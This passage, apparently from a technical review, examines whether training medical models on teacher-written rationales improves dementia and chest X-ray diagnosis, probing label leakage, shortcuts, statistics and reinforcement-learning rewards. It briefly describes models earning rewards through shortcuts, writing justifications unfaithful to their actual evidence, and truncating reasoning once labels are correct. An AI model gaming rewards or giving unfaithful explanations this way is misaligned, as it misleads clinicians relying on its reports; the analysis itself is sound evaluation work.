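Su and colleagues tested putting the label before the same kind of rationale. For Qwen2.5-7B, the AUC was 0.814 with the label first, 0.738 with the rationale first and 0.782 with labels alone. Their other explanation for the harm was that the label is a tiny part of a target that includes a rationale. But the label's share is just as small when it comes first, so this can't be the main problem if the other settings were equal.

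The test's rationale-first AUC of 0.738 is higher than the best rationale-first result in the main experiment, 0.698, so something other than the order must have differed between the two experiments. The paper gives neither the settings nor confidence intervals for this test. With 853 patients, an AUC near 0.8 has a margin of error of about 0.04, so the advantage of label-first training over labels alone could be due to chance.

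Even a real advantage would not show that the model reasons its way to a diagnosis. The rationale can only have helped during training, by changing the weights the model also uses to predict. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, tested what this help depends on, using three small models and three sets of commonsense questions. The table gives the accuracy of one model, GPT-2, on one set, CommonsenseQA.

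| Training target | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Label only | 63.1% |
| Rationale, then label | 67.2% |
| Label, then rationale | 70.9% |
| Label, then rationale with its words shuffled | 69.6% |
| Rationale with its words shuffled, then label | 34.6% |

When the rationale came after the label, a rationale with its words scrambled worked nearly as well as a coherent one. The benefit seems to come from learning which words go with a question and its answer. Ross and colleagues found that shuffled rationales did harm, but the results are compatible because they moved whole rationales to the wrong examples, which broke that association. In this study, unlike the dementia study, rationales placed before the label also beat labels alone.

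A label-first rationale is also a poor guide to why the model made its prediction. Training teaches the model to justify whatever label it has just given, so it will justify a wrong diagnosis as readily as a right one. If the label came from a shortcut, the loss does not reward the model for including that shortcut in the rationale.

### Earlier results in favour of rationales

Two earlier studies reported that rationales improved diagnosis. In *Large Language Models Are Clinical Reasoners* (2024), Kwon, Ong and colleagues trained models to sort people into Alzheimer's disease, mild cognitive impairment and normal cognition. The input text gave the person's age, education, score on a short cognitive test, genetic risk and a description of their brain scan, such as "severe hippocampal atrophy". The training used the same arrangement that failed on the UK Biobank records: GPT-4 wrote the rationales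 after seeing the true diagnosis, and the models learned to produce the rationale before the diagnosis.

On test patients from the American ADNI dataset, which also supplied the training data, student models trained with rationales were more accurate than those trained without them. On an external test with 428 people from an Australian study, the text-only students reached 66% to 70%, compared with 63% for GPT-4 and 48% for networks given only the scan. These results show that the students worked on new patients, but not that the rationales were the reason, because the external test did not include a language model trained on labels alone. Such a model might also have beaten GPT-4, which was not fine-tuned. The scan-only networks lacked the cognitive test score, which could explain their lower result.

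Some of the students received the scan as well as the text, which makes this one of the few early tests of rationales in a multimodal model. Adding the scan did not reliably improve scores. The text-only version of the largest student, LLaMA2 7B, scored 71.5% on ADNI, while its two versions with the scan scored 69.0% and 68.5%.

The difference in input may explain why rationales helped on ADNI and hurt on UK Biobank. Su and colleagues argue that when a few strong signs distinguish the patients, the same evidence makes a rationale plausible and a prediction accurate, but when the signal is spread over many weak signs, plausibility and accuracy depend on different evidence. A shrunken hippocampus and a low cognitive score both convince clinicians and help a model predict. They also make it harder for a teacher to argue for either outcome, so knowing the diagnosis changes the rationale less.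 The choice of metric could also contribute, because Kwon and colleagues measured accuracy, which is less sensitive than AUC to overconfident scores. Nobody has tested these explanations by training on both datasets with the same models and metrics.

The ADNI study's own rationales also contain evidence of the mismatch. Two radiologists rated rationales for patients whom all five models had misdiagnosed. The rationales GPT-4 wrote when given the true diagnosis scored lower on every criterion than those it wrote without the diagnosis. The available record for these patients evidently pointed to another diagnosis, so GPT-4 had to argue against the evidence when given the true one. Instructing GPT-4 to pretend not to know the diagnosis apparently did not solve this problem.

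Better rationales might still help. Song, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Does Rationale Quality Matter?*, trained student models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to detect depression in Reddit posts. A teacher model generated ten rationales for each post by a depressed writer, GPT-4o scored them against the diagnostic criteria for depression, and the student was trained on the highest-scoring one. This selection raised accuracy in 26 of the 27 combinations of three teachers, three students and three prompts. With GPT-4o as the teacher, Mistral as the student and a standard prompt, accuracy rose from 86.6% to 91.0%.

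This doesn't contradict the dementia result. Song and colleagues put the label before the rationale, and the label was the teacher's own prediction, so their training had no label-knowledge mismatch. Their main comparison, between selected and unselected rationales, didn't include a model fine-tuned on labels alone.

The selection may also have improved the labels. The teacher produced its prediction and its rationale together, so a rationale that listed several symptoms of depression probably came with the right label, and one that listed none probably came with the wrong label. Choosing the highest-scoring rationale would then discard some of the teacher's mistakes. Training on the selected labels without their rationales would show how much of the gain came from the better labels.

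Their dataset also allows an easy shortcut. The posts come from forums about mental disorders and from randomly chosen forums, so a model can do well by recognising the topic. A rationale that cites symptoms of depression would be right about most posts from the mental disorder forums, whether the model had learned to recognise depression or only forums where people discuss it.

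## Dementia detection from speech: rationales and transfer between two datasets

Rationales that name the signs of disease can help a speech model more than a model that reads health records, because the speech model has to find those signs in a recording. In *Do Multimodal Large Language Models Need Reasoning to Classify Dementia from Speech?*, Wang, Rezaii and colleagues (2026) trained models on one dementia dataset and tested them on another. Their rationale-based method, DeTAiL, did better on the unfamiliar dataset than a simpler method without rationales, whichever dataset they trained on.

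The first dataset, ADReSS, is the cleaned and balanced subset of the Pitt recordings, with 108 people for training and 48 for testing. The second, LEADS, is a study of early-onset Alzheimer's disease with more than 300 participants, whose average age is 57. They are classed as having Alzheimer's, other cognitive impairment or normal cognition. The two datasets also use different speaking tasks. People transcribed the ADReSS recordings, while the speech recogniser Whisper transcribed those in LEADS. These differences make each dataset a demanding external test for a model trained on the other.

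### How DeTAiL works

DeTAiL trains Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, an open model that accepts sound and text, in three stages, starting with rationale distillation. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a Google model, receives the transcript and the correct label and is told to explain why the label is appropriate. It must cite observable evidence, such as repetition, word-finding difficulty or missing parts of the story, without contradicting or mentioning the label. For LEADS, the team withheld the audio from Gemini to protect patients' privacy. Qwen then learns to write the rationale followed by the diagnosis. Unlike Gemini, it is not given the label, which creates the label-knowledge mismatch.

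The second stage is GRPO with four answers per recording. Each answer is rewarded separately for the correct diagnosis and for the required format, but not for a sound rationale.

In the last stage, a small neural network replaces the written diagnosis. Qwen processes the recording, the transcript and a rationale, and the small network receives the average of the activations in Qwen's last layer:

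h̄ = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_L) / L

Each h is the list of activations at one token, and L is the total number of tokens in the prompt and rationale. The small network learns to predict the diagnosis from h̄. It can use information from the rationale, but also any information about the recording or transcript that remains after averaging, including a shortcut.

### Results within each dataset

On ADReSS, each stage seemed to improve the AUC:

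| Model | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no further training | 0.476 | 52.1% |
| Qwen, GRPO alone | 0.863 | 79.0% |
| Qwen, teacher rationales | 0.889 | 87.5% |
| Qwen, teacher rationales, then GRPO | 0.905 | 85.3% |
| Untrained Qwen with small network, no rationales | 0.889 | 87.5% |
| DeTAiL, teacher's rationales | 0.924 | 85.4% |
| DeTAiL, its own rationales | 0.936 | 89.5% |
| BERT and Whisper combined | 0.941 | 87.5% |

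Combining BERT and Whisper, two much older and smaller networks that write no rationale, gave the highest AUC. But the differences among the top scores mean little because the test set has only 24 patients and 24 healthy people. At that size, an AUC of 0.9 has a margin of error of about 0.09, and the gap between 87.5% and 89.5% accuracy is a difference of one person classified correctly.

Comparing GRPO alone with GRPO after distillation comes closest to isolating the effect of the rationales. The AUC was 0.863 with GRPO alone and 0.905 when distillation came first. But distillation also trained the model on the correct diagnoses, since each target ended with one. Supervised fine-tuning on those diagnoses alone, followed by the same GRPO, might have produced the same gain.

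LEADS includes a version of Qwen with supervised fine-tuning but no distilled rationales. The table gives the mean AUC and its spread across ten rounds of cross-validation, in which each tenth of the participants serves once as the test set.

| Model | Impaired or healthy | Alzheimer's or other impairment | All three groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, supervised fine-tuning | 0.831 ± 0.110 | 0.537 ± 0.188 | 0.720 ± 0.090 |
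| Qwen, GRPO alone | 0.817 ± 0.120 | 0.599 ± 0.271 | 0.731 ± 0.124 |
| Qwen, teacher rationales, then GRPO | 0.862 ± 0.059 | 0.609 ± 0.237 | 0.772 ± 0.068 |
| Untrained Qwen with small network | 0.944 ± 0.065 | 0.839 ± 0.155 | 0.887 ± 0.071 |
| DeTAiL, teacher's rationales | 0.919 ± 0.071 | 0.844 ± 0.124 | 0.861 ± 0.068 |
| DeTAiL, its own rationales | 0.913 ± 0.062 | 0.863 ± 0.105 | 0.847 ± 0.054 |
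| BERT and Whisper combined | 0.963 ± 0.060 | 0.891 ± 0.092 | 0.819 ± 0.099 |

Among the trained versions that write out a diagnosis, the one with rationales again did best, although Qwen with no further training was better at telling Alzheimer's from other impairment, with an AUC of 0.719. But the small network on top of Qwen with no further training beat all of them by a wide margin, and DeTAiL's additional stages lowered two of that network's three scores. Using a larger model helped more than adding rationales. The same small network on Qwen3-Omni-30B, also with no further training, reached 0.966, 0.938 and 0.915.

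Wang and colleagues suggest that the LEADS rationales were worse because Gemini wrote them without hearing the recordings. That is plausible, but the label-knowledge mismatch could also explain the result. Rationales that Qwen writes itself could have a milder form of this mismatch. Qwen trained on Gemini's text for 20 epochs, so it may partly reproduce memorised rationales for the training patients, which it can't do for new patients.

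The LEADS transcripts may also contain a shortcut. BERT had an AUC of 0.962 on Whisper's transcripts and 0.941 on the manual ones. The difference is well within the spread, but if it is real, Whisper's errors carry information about the diagnosis. Such errors can come from slurred or hesitant speech, which would be a sign of disease, or from background noise, which would not.

### Transfer to the other dataset

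In the next table, the last column shows how well the same method did when its training data came from the test dataset.

| Training data | Test data | Model | AUC on the new dataset | AUC within that dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEADS | ADReSS | Untrained Qwen with small network | 0.782 ± 0.060 | 0.889 |
| LEADS | ADReSS | DeTAiL | 0.823 ± 0.052 | 0.924 or 0.936 |
| ADReSS | LEADS | Untrained Qwen with small network | 0.775 ± 0.162 | 0.944 |
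| ADReSS | LEADS | DeTAiL | 0.853 ± 0.103 | 0.919 or 0.913 |
| ADReSS | LEADS | Qwen, GRPO alone | 0.784 ± 0.099 | 0.817 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that activations from a model that has a rationale can improve transfer between datasets, even where the rationale does not improve accuracy within a dataset. The evidence for this is stronger in one direction of transfer than in the other.

When both methods were trained on LEADS and tested on ADReSS, DeTAiL's advantage over the simpler method was 0.041. When both were trained on ADReSS, it was 0.035 or 0.047, depending on the rationales. DeTAiL therefore lost about as much as the simpler method when the training data came from LEADS, which doesn't look like reduced dependence on something peculiar to that dataset.

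On LEADS, DeTAiL did slightly worse than the simpler method when both were trained on LEADS, but 0.078 better when both were trained on ADReSS. A method that had stopped using a shortcut would show this pattern, because it would lose a cue that works within the dataset and do better on new patients. Overfitting could produce the same pattern without any shortcut, since the simpler method had only 108 training patients and may have fitted accidental details of Qwen's activations.

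The spreads are wide in both directions. If they are standard deviations over ten independent rounds, the advantages of 0.041 and 0.078 are about 1.6 and 1.3 standard errors, short of the usual threshold of about 2. The effect could still be real despite the overlapping spreads, because one method could be better in every round while both vary a lot between rounds. Round-by-round differences would show whether this happened, but the paper gives only the averages. On ADReSS, the test set is the same 48 people every round, so the spread there leaves out the uncertainty from testing on so few people.

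Even if the improvement were certain, it would be hard to attribute to the rationales, because DeTAiL differs from the simpler method in four ways: supervised training on the labels, training on the rationales, GRPO, and a rationale in the input at test time. The comparison lacks a control in which Qwen is fine-tuned on labels alone, with the same small network on top. The transfer results also omit the combined BERT and Whisper model, which did best on ADReSS, so they don't show whether DeTAiL transfers better than a conventional classifier.

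The team also tried to adapt a GRPO-trained model to LEADS without LEADS labels. The model gave several answers for each new patient, the majority answer became a provisional label, and GRPO rewarded the answers that agreed with it. The AUC fell from 0.784 to 0.756. If a shortcut leads the model to the wrong diagnosis in three of four answers, this procedure rewards those three answers and makes the error more likely.

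### Could the teacher's rationales have revealed the diagnosis?

To check Gemini's rationales, the team trained DeTAiL with them and obtained an AUC of 1.00 for distinguishing impaired from healthy participants and 0.93 for distinguishing Alzheimer's from other impairment. They take this as a sign that the rationales are consistent with the labels, but it also suggests that the rationales reveal the labels. No method in the study came close to a perfect score from speech, so the extra information must have come from Gemini, which had been given the diagnosis. Gemini was instructed not to name the diagnosis, but its choice of evidence still revealed it.

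If DeTAiL had received such rationales for the test patients, its results would not measure diagnosis from speech. The main results suggest that it did not, because the version listed with teacher's rationales reached 0.919 on LEADS, and leaked labels should have produced something close to 1. The paper doesn't explain how that version differs from the check, or whether the transfer results used the teacher's rationales or the model's own. The transfer AUCs of 0.823 and 0.853 also make a complete leak unlikely. A partial leak is harder to exclude, since a network trained on one dataset might be less able to use the hints in the other dataset's rationales. Rationales that Qwen writes for new patients cannot leak labels in this way, because Qwen doesn't have those patients' labels.

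### Which evidence the model used

Wang and colleagues also examined what kinds of evidence DeTAiL's rationales cite on ADReSS. They searched the text for keywords and calculated how often the diagnosis was right when a rationale mentioned each kind. Among the frequent kinds, the diagnosis was right most often when the rationale mentioned repeated words or self-corrections, and least often when it mentioned the coherence of the story.

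This shows which rationales accompany correct diagnoses, but not which evidence the model used to make those diagnoses. A patient who repeats words may also be easy to diagnose for other reasons. Deleting the repetitions from both the transcript and the recording would show whether the diagnosis changes without them. Wang and colleagues warn against treating the rationales as faithful clinical explanations without further validation.

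Background noise is unlikely to explain most of the simpler method's performance. With audio alone, its small network on an untrained Qwen had an AUC of only 0.628 on ADReSS and 0.663 on LEADS, compared with 0.889 and 0.944 when it also had the transcript. This comparison did not include DeTAiL, whose training could have made Qwen more sensitive to noise. Transcripts can also contain shortcuts.

### Instructions to reason are not training on rationales

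Some other work on "chain of thought" for dementia tests something different. In *Reasoning-Based Approach with Chain-of-Thought for Alzheimer's Detection* (2025), Park, Choi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, with a layer on top that outputs only a diagnosis. The chain of thought is a set of instructions in the prompt to check whether the speaker mentions 12 things in the Cookie Theft picture, such as the stool, the sink and the cookie, and then to consider awareness of hazards and the flow of the story. The model never writes any reasoning, and it is trained to predict only the label, whether or not the prompt includes these instructions.

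| Transcripts | Accuracy without instructions | Accuracy with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 75.0% | 83.3% |
| Manual | 83.3% | 87.5% |

These results are all for the 48 ADReSS test speakers, so the instructions corrected a net four diagnoses with Whisper's transcripts and two with the manual ones. The paper's headline improvement of 16.7% appears to compare the lowest figure in the table with the highest, which would combine the effect of the instructions with that of better transcripts. Interviewers tend to prompt people who hesitate, so Park and colleagues removed one possible shortcut by using only the participants' speech. They had no external test, and a checklist of objects in one picture would not help with a different speaking task.

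Prompting a model to reason, without any training, can also raise its score. *Cross-Lingual Alzheimer's Disease Detection with Multimodal LLMs* (2026) prompted Qwen2.5-Omni with worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, and Wang and colleagues cite its result on ADReSS as 83.3%. In their text, they call this figure an AUC and compare it with the untrained model's 0.476, but their table appears to list it as an accuracy, and it corresponds to exactly 40 of 48 people. If so, it should be compared with the untrained model's accuracy of 52.1%. The improvement could come from the worked examples as easily as from the reasoning.

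*MMSE-Calibrated Few-Shot Prompting for Alzheimer's Detection* (Sweidan, El-Yacoubi and Semmar, 2025) compared two kinds of worked example on ADReSS. One gave a probability of disease based on the person's score on a short cognitive test, and the other gave both a probability and reasoning by GPT-5. The reasoning evidently wasn't needed to reach the same performance, since accuracy was 82% with either kind and the AUC was 0.86 with probabilities alone and 0.83 with reasoning added.

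### Transfer to Mandarin

*CogBench* (2025), by Feng, Luo and colleagues, tests transfer between languages. The team gave Qwen2-Audio each training patient's recording, transcript and correct label, had it write a rationale, and then fine-tuned it on these rationales. They used CIR-E, 153 recordings from older people in Jiangsu, China, only for testing. The table shows macro F1.

| Training data | ADReSSo (English) | NCMMSC (Mandarin) | CIR-E (Mandarin) |
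|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| ADReSSo | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| NCMMSC | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.51 |

Training on English hardly improved the Mandarin scores. This may be partly because ADReSSo has two diagnostic groups and the Mandarin datasets have three, so the English examples include no diagnosis of mild impairment. Training on Mandarin nearly doubled the score on CIR-E, whose patients come from another source. But the comparison is again with an untrained model and with much smaller networks that only had the audio. Fine-tuning Qwen2-Audio on the NCMMSC labels alone might have improved the score as much.

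*Cross-Linguistic Persona-Driven Data Synthesis for Robust Multimodal Cognitive Decline Detection* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, presents written reasoning as a way to reduce shortcut learning. The researchers added up to 500 simulated patients per diagnosis, with invented descriptions and cloned voices, and again trained Qwen2-Audio on rationales. The model reached a macro F1 of 0.81 on ADReSS and 0.49 on CIR-E. These scores can't establish that the reasoning reduced shortcuts, because the simulated patients could have helped by themselves. The simulated patients may protect better than the rationales against one shortcut, the background noise of a real clinic. A model trained only on simulated patients could hardly have learned that noise from them, and it still scored 0.77 on ADReSS.

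### A label-only comparison with an external test

In *ADReasoner*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) compare training on labels alone with training on rationales, which the transfer study did not do. They trained versions of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on Pitt and tested them on two other speech datasets, PROCESS-1 and PROCESS-2. The label-only version followed the instruction tuning in the cross-lingual paper. For their own model, ADReasoner, they also used 6,545 synthetic recordings, trained it to recognise 12 signs such as pause length and vocabulary, and then applied GRPO.

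| Model | Macro F1, Pitt | Macro F1, average of PROCESS datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni, no further training | 0.544 | 0.589 |
| Fine-tuned on labels | 0.747 | 0.607 |
| Fine-tuned on rationales | 0.754 | 0.624 |
| ADReasoner | 0.807 | 0.657 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B, no further training | 0.579 | 0.647 |

Rationales raised the external score by 0.017 over labels alone. If both versions trained on the same recordings, this small gain is a direct estimate of what rationales add for new speakers. The two external datasets contain only 66 recordings from people with Alzheimer's, so the gain could easily be due to chance. ADReasoner gained more, but it differs from the label-only version in many ways besides the rationales. A larger model with no dementia training did almost as well.

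Most of what the models learned from Pitt did not carry over to other datasets. Fine-tuning on rationales added 0.210 to the untrained model's score on Pitt and 0.035 elsewhere. Shortcuts are one possible reason, but the share of recordings from people with Alzheimer's also affects the score. That share is about 57% in the Pitt test set, compared with 16% and 20% in the PROCESS datasets. A model that correctly classifies 81% of patients and 81% of healthy people in every dataset would have a macro F1 of about 0.81 on Pitt and 0.74 on the PROCESS datasets. That difference would account for nearly half of ADReasoner's drop.

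ADReasoner's GRPO stage also rewards the rationales directly. One reward measures how closely a rationale resembles a reference rationale written by GPT-5.4 and how many of the same signs it mentions. Another uses a separate classifier to estimate how well the rationale supports the model's own diagnosis. On Pitt, macro F1 was 0.792 with rewards for only the format and the diagnosis, and 0.807 with the full set, a difference of about two recordings out of 109. The team compared the rewards only on Pitt, so the effect on external patients is unknown.

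The reward for consistency makes the rationale agree with the diagnosis, whether or not the diagnosis is right. A model could earn it by basing its diagnosis on a shortcut and then citing pauses that fit. Five reviewers rated a sample of ADReasoner's rationales on a five-point scale for qualities such as factual and clinical validity. The average was 4.15 on Pitt and 4.02 on the PROCESS datasets, so a clinician reading the rationales would have had little warning that the diagnoses were much less reliable on PROCESS.

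## Chest X-ray classification: rationale training followed by reinforcement learning

In *Benchmark Success, Clinical Failure*, Berger, Bergau and colleagues (2025) trained a chest X-ray model called ChexReason on rationales and then with GRPO. They tested it after each stage on images from two hospitals that had supplied none of the training images. None of the dementia studies tested a rationale-trained model on new patients both before and after GRPO, so they can't show how the reinforcement learning affected transfer. Rationale training improved ChexReason's score at one of the hospitals, but GRPO then cancelled the improvement. The team's explanation is that the rationales taught the model features that do not depend on the institution, whereas GRPO pushed it towards patterns specific to the benchmark.

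### The two stages

ChexReason started as MedGemma-4B, a small version of Google's medical model. It decides which of 14 labels apply to a chest X-ray. Twelve are findings such as pneumonia or edema, and the other two are "No Finding" and "Support Devices", which covers tubes and other equipment. All the training images came from MIMIC-CXR, a dataset whose labels were extracted from radiologists' reports by a program.

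The first stage was supervised fine-tuning on 2,000 images with rationales written by Gemini 2.5. Gemini was given the correct labels and told to write as if it were reasoning independently. As with the dementia records, the rationales therefore came from a model that already knew the labels, while the model trained on them has to predict the labels itself. Radiologists in Bonn reviewed 100 examples, and the team refined its instructions to Gemini in response. The team also chose the images so that every label appeared in at least 5% of them, which made rare findings more common than in the full dataset.

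The second stage was GRPO on 1,000 other MIMIC-CXR images, with four answers per image. Its main reward was the Jaccard similarity between the model's labels and the correct ones:

J = number of labels in both lists / number of labels in either list

Suppose a patient has edema, a pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) and a support device, and the model gives these four answers:

| Labels in the answer | In both lists | In either list | Reward |
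|---|---|---|---|
| Edema, pleural effusion, support devices | 3 | 3 | 1.00 |
| Edema, pleural effusion | 2 | 3 | 0.67 |
| Edema, pleural effusion, pneumonia | 2 | 4 | 0.50 |
| No finding | 0 | 4 | 0.00 |

The average reward is 0.54, so GRPO makes the first two answers more likely and the other two less likely. The third answer has the same correct findings as the second, but its false alarm lowers its reward below the average.

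An answer in the wrong format receives no reward, and an answer of fewer than 250 tokens loses some of its reward. The rationale does not otherwise affect the reward. The team also tried a more complex scoring system with larger penalties for wrongly giving common labels, but it did no better.

### Back to the starting point

The table shows macro F1, here the average of the F1 scores for the individual labels, on 518 CheXpert images and 488 NIH images.

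| Model | CheXpert | NIH |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B, no further training | 0.362 | 0.243 |
| After rationale training | 0.282 | 0.299 |
| After GRPO (ChexReason) | 0.346 | 0.243 |

The paper's headline figures, a 23% improvement on CheXpert and a 19% drop on NIH, compare ChexReason with the rationale-trained model. After both training stages, ChexReason was slightly worse than the original MedGemma on CheXpert and no better on NIH.

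CheXpert is also an external test, because its images come from Stanford, although Berger and colleagues sometimes call it in-distribution. It uses the same labels as MIMIC-CXR, whereas NIH has its own categories and does not mark uncertain findings. If GRPO fits a model more closely to the MIMIC-CXR labels, the model could therefore improve on CheXpert and get worse on NIH without using any hospital-specific cues.

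### Fourteen labels against nine

The team draws attention to the fact that only the rationale-trained model scored higher on NIH (0.299) than on CheXpert (0.282). But the CheXpert average covers 14 labels and the NIH average only nine. Averaging the paper's CheXpert scores over the same nine labels changes the picture:

| Model | CheXpert, 14 labels | CheXpert, nine labels | NIH, nine labels |
|---|---|---|---|
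| MedGemma-4B | 0.362 | 0.302 | 0.243 |
| After rationale training | 0.282 | 0.264 | 0.299 |
| After GRPO | 0.346 | 0.274 | 0.243 |

GRPO improved the CheXpert score by 23% on the original label set, but by only 4% on the shared labels. About two-thirds of the original gain came from "Lung Opacity", a broad label for abnormal white areas in the lung. The NIH test does not include this label. MedGemma's F1 on it was 0.748 originally, 0.161 after rationale training and 0.743 after GRPO. GRPO therefore restored an ability, or perhaps only a labelling habit, that the rationale training had removed.

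As with the Pitt and PROCESS recordings, F1 depends on how common the condition is, so scores from two hospitals are hard to compare even when the labels match. Comparing models on the same images avoids this problem, so the best evidence for the team's conclusion is the NIH column, where the score rose by 0.056 with rationale training and fell by the same amount with GRPO.

### Did the rationales teach features that transfer?

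Over four-fifths of the rise on NIH came from one finding, pneumothorax, which is air between the lung and the chest wall. The original MedGemma identified no cases of it correctly, giving an F1 of 0, and the rationale-trained model had an F1 of 0.416. Without pneumothorax, the average F1 rose from 0.273 to 0.284. But on CheXpert, rationale training lowered the F1 for pneumothorax from 0.308 to 0.179. If the rationales had taught the model to recognise the condition in any hospital, both scores should have risen.

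A simpler explanation is that fine-tuning may have made the model more likely to name rare findings, because every label appeared in at least 5% of the images selected for training. Training on the same 2,000 images with labels alone could have had the same effect.

The difference could also be due to chance, and the paper gives no confidence intervals to rule this out. Suppose 25 patients have a finding, and a model detects ten of them and wrongly flags ten other patients. Its F1 would be 0.44, with a standard error of about 0.09. The average F1 over nine such findings would have a standard error of about 0.03, so a gap of 0.056 between two models is not conclusive.

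The rationale training was also limited in what it could teach the model about images, because the team kept the vision encoder frozen during this stage. The encoder converts the radiograph into input for the language model, so the training could change how the language model used the visual features but couldn't create new ones. This rules out most of the hoped-for benefit, which was that writing about shadows would teach a model to detect them.

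Berger and colleagues did not test for shortcuts directly. They cite other research in which networks learned spurious features early in training, and in which distillation from an unbiased teacher reduced such learning. Either effect may have occurred in ChexReason, but this is untested. They could test it by swapping the side letters between radiographs, as DeGrave and colleagues did, and checking whether the swap changes the rationale-trained model's output less than the original model's, and whether it changes the output more after GRPO.

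### Labels alone and the format of the rationale

The study includes label-only fine-tuning, but only on 500 validation images from MIMIC-CXR, the source of the training images. The team compared it with fine-tuning on three kinds of rationale and repeated the comparison with Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a general-purpose model. Micro F1 pools the decisions on all labels, so common labels dominate it.

| Training target | MedGemma, macro F1 | MedGemma, micro F1 | Qwen, macro F1 | Qwen, micro F1 |
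|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.241 | 0.461 | 0.080 | 0.249 |
| Short free rationale | 0.253 | 0.415 | 0.131 | 0.200 |
| Narrative rationale | 0.180 | 0.376 | 0.075 | 0.264 |
| 12-step rationale | 0.139 | 0.293 | 0.208 | 0.371 |

Training MedGemma on short rationales gave a slightly higher macro F1 but a lower micro F1 than training on labels alone. The team chose the short-rationale version for GRPO and the external tests. They didn't test the label-only version on CheXpert or NIH, so the experiment can't show whether the rationales caused the better NIH score.

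The 12-step format, which leads the model through the parts of the chest in a fixed order, was the worst format for MedGemma and the best for Qwen. Berger and colleagues suggest that a general model like Qwen needs this structure because it lacks medical knowledge, while a medical model like MedGemma has already learned how to get from image to label. The format seems to have helped Qwen, which found 44% of the labelled findings with it, compared with 20% when fine-tuned on labels alone, at about the same precision. But Qwen's scores were low in every format, and none of its fine-tuned versions went through GRPO or an external test.

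Fine-tuning MedGemma on rationales lowered its macro F1 compared with only prompting for them. The score fell from 0.270 to 0.180 with narratives and from 0.245 to 0.139 with the 12 steps. Part of the drop with narratives was due to formatting errors, which affected 21% of the outputs after training.

The validation results also weaken the idea that GRPO had optimised the model too aggressively. If GRPO had fitted the model to its training source in a way that made it worse at other hospitals, the model should have done clearly better on images from that source. But at its best point, GRPO had raised macro F1 only from 0.253 to 0.258 and had lowered micro F1 from 0.415 to 0.391. By the end of training, macro F1 had fallen to 0.242.

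### The same recipe with far more data

Berger and colleagues argue that the problem lies in reinforcement learning itself rather than in their small dataset, because a much larger project had a similar result. *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (Myronenko, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes that project's model, NV-Reason-CXR-3B, which NVIDIA built from Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

Its rationales came from radiologists' reports. The team recorded radiologists thinking aloud about 100 radiographs, then had the language model GPT-OSS-120B rewrite 100,000 MIMIC-CXR reports in the same style. The radiologists who wrote those reports had seen the images, so the text includes details that a list of labels doesn't, such as the position of a tube. But the rewriting also adds details that aren't in the reports. In the paper's own example, the report mentions a small pneumothorax on the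 right side, and the rewritten version places it in the lower lobe and adds that the collarbones and ribs are normal.

GRPO training then used all 227,000 MIMIC-CXR studies, sampling 16 answers per image and applying the same Jaccard reward. The team tested the model on 518 CheXpert images that radiologists had labelled by hand.

| Rationales in the first stage | Macro F1 before GRPO | Macro F1 after GRPO |
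|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 0.422 | 0.597 |
| 100,000 | 0.497 | 0.600 |

GRPO greatly improved performance at a hospital that was absent from training, which is evidence against GRPO generally harming transfer. The number of rationales mattered before GRPO but hardly at all afterwards. The paper doesn't report a model trained with GRPO and no rationales, so it is unclear whether the rationales were needed. It also doesn't report fine-tuning on the labels of all 227,000 studies, so the gain may have come from the additional labelled images rather than from GRPO.

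The labels seem to have depended little on much of the written reasoning. Without a penalty for short answers, the model learned to cut its reasoning short once its list of labels was correct, and it stopped describing normal airways, bones and lungs. The team therefore subtracted up to one point from answers of fewer than 400 tokens (0.25 for a 300-token answer). The penalty keeps the reasoning long but doesn't make the labels depend on it.

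Berger and colleagues tested the finished NV-Reason-CXR-3B and obtained a macro F1 of 0.755 on CheXpert and 0.297 on NIH, which they interpret as the same failure as ChexReason's. The drop is still large on the nine labels the datasets share, where the CheXpert score is 0.688. But they did not test the model on NIH images before GRPO, so the drop can't be attributed to GRPO. The model's NIH score is also nearly the same as the 0.299 of their rationale-trained MedGemma, which they recommend for its transfer. Its drop is larger than MedGemma's because it scored much higher on CheXpert.

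It is also unclear why Berger and colleagues measured 0.755 on CheXpert when Myronenko and colleagues had measured 0.600, both using 518 images. For fractures, the F1 was 0.75 in one evaluation and 0.20 in the other. Berger and colleagues describe CheXpert's labels as the output of an automated program, so the two teams may have scored the model against different labels. The released model may also have been trained on different data. NVIDIA's *NV-Reason-CXR-3B Overview* lists MIMIC-CXR, the NIH dataset and CheXpert as data for training, testing and evaluation, without giving the role of each. If the training included CheXpert images, 0.755 would not be an external result, and a drop on NIH would be expected with or without GRPO.

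### A chest drain as evidence

Myronenko and colleagues report one error that looks like a shortcut. The model diagnosed a pneumothorax that was not there, and when asked for its evidence, it cited a chest drain. Doctors insert drains to treat pneumothorax, so the two often appear together in the training images. A model that relies on the drain would do well on treated patients but miss those who still need a diagnosis.

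When an image shows both the drain and the air, a diagnosis based on the drain gets the same Jaccard reward as one based on the air. The reward penalises the shortcut only on images that show one without the other.

The team thinks the error shows an advantage of written reasoning, because a radiologist who reads that the evidence is a drain can reject the diagnosis. A radiologist could do that here, but the model gave its explanation only after a follow-up question, and a model can also rely on a drain while describing a collapsed lung. The case doesn't establish that the drain determined the answer, or how often drains do. Erasing drains from images of patients with and without pneumothorax would test both.

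The team also asked two radiologists to read ten cases, first without AI, then with the model's labels and finally with its full reasoning. They rated their confidence about half a point higher on a five-point scale with the reasoning than with the labels alone. The fixed order may have contributed, since they were reading each case for the third time by the time they saw the reasoning. More confidence is useful if the diagnosis is right, but the study was too small to show whether the reasoning also made wrong diagnoses more convincing.

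Developers have continued to combine the two stages. *NV-Reason-CT* (2026) applies them to CT scans and reports a macro F1 of 0.614 on the CT-RATE dataset. *A Reasoning-Enabled Vision-Language Foundation Model for Chest X-ray Interpretation* (2026), which introduces the CheXOne model, concludes that explicit reasoning can improve performance. A model trained with both stages may score better because of explicit reasoning, but the improvement could also come from more labelled data or from the reward.

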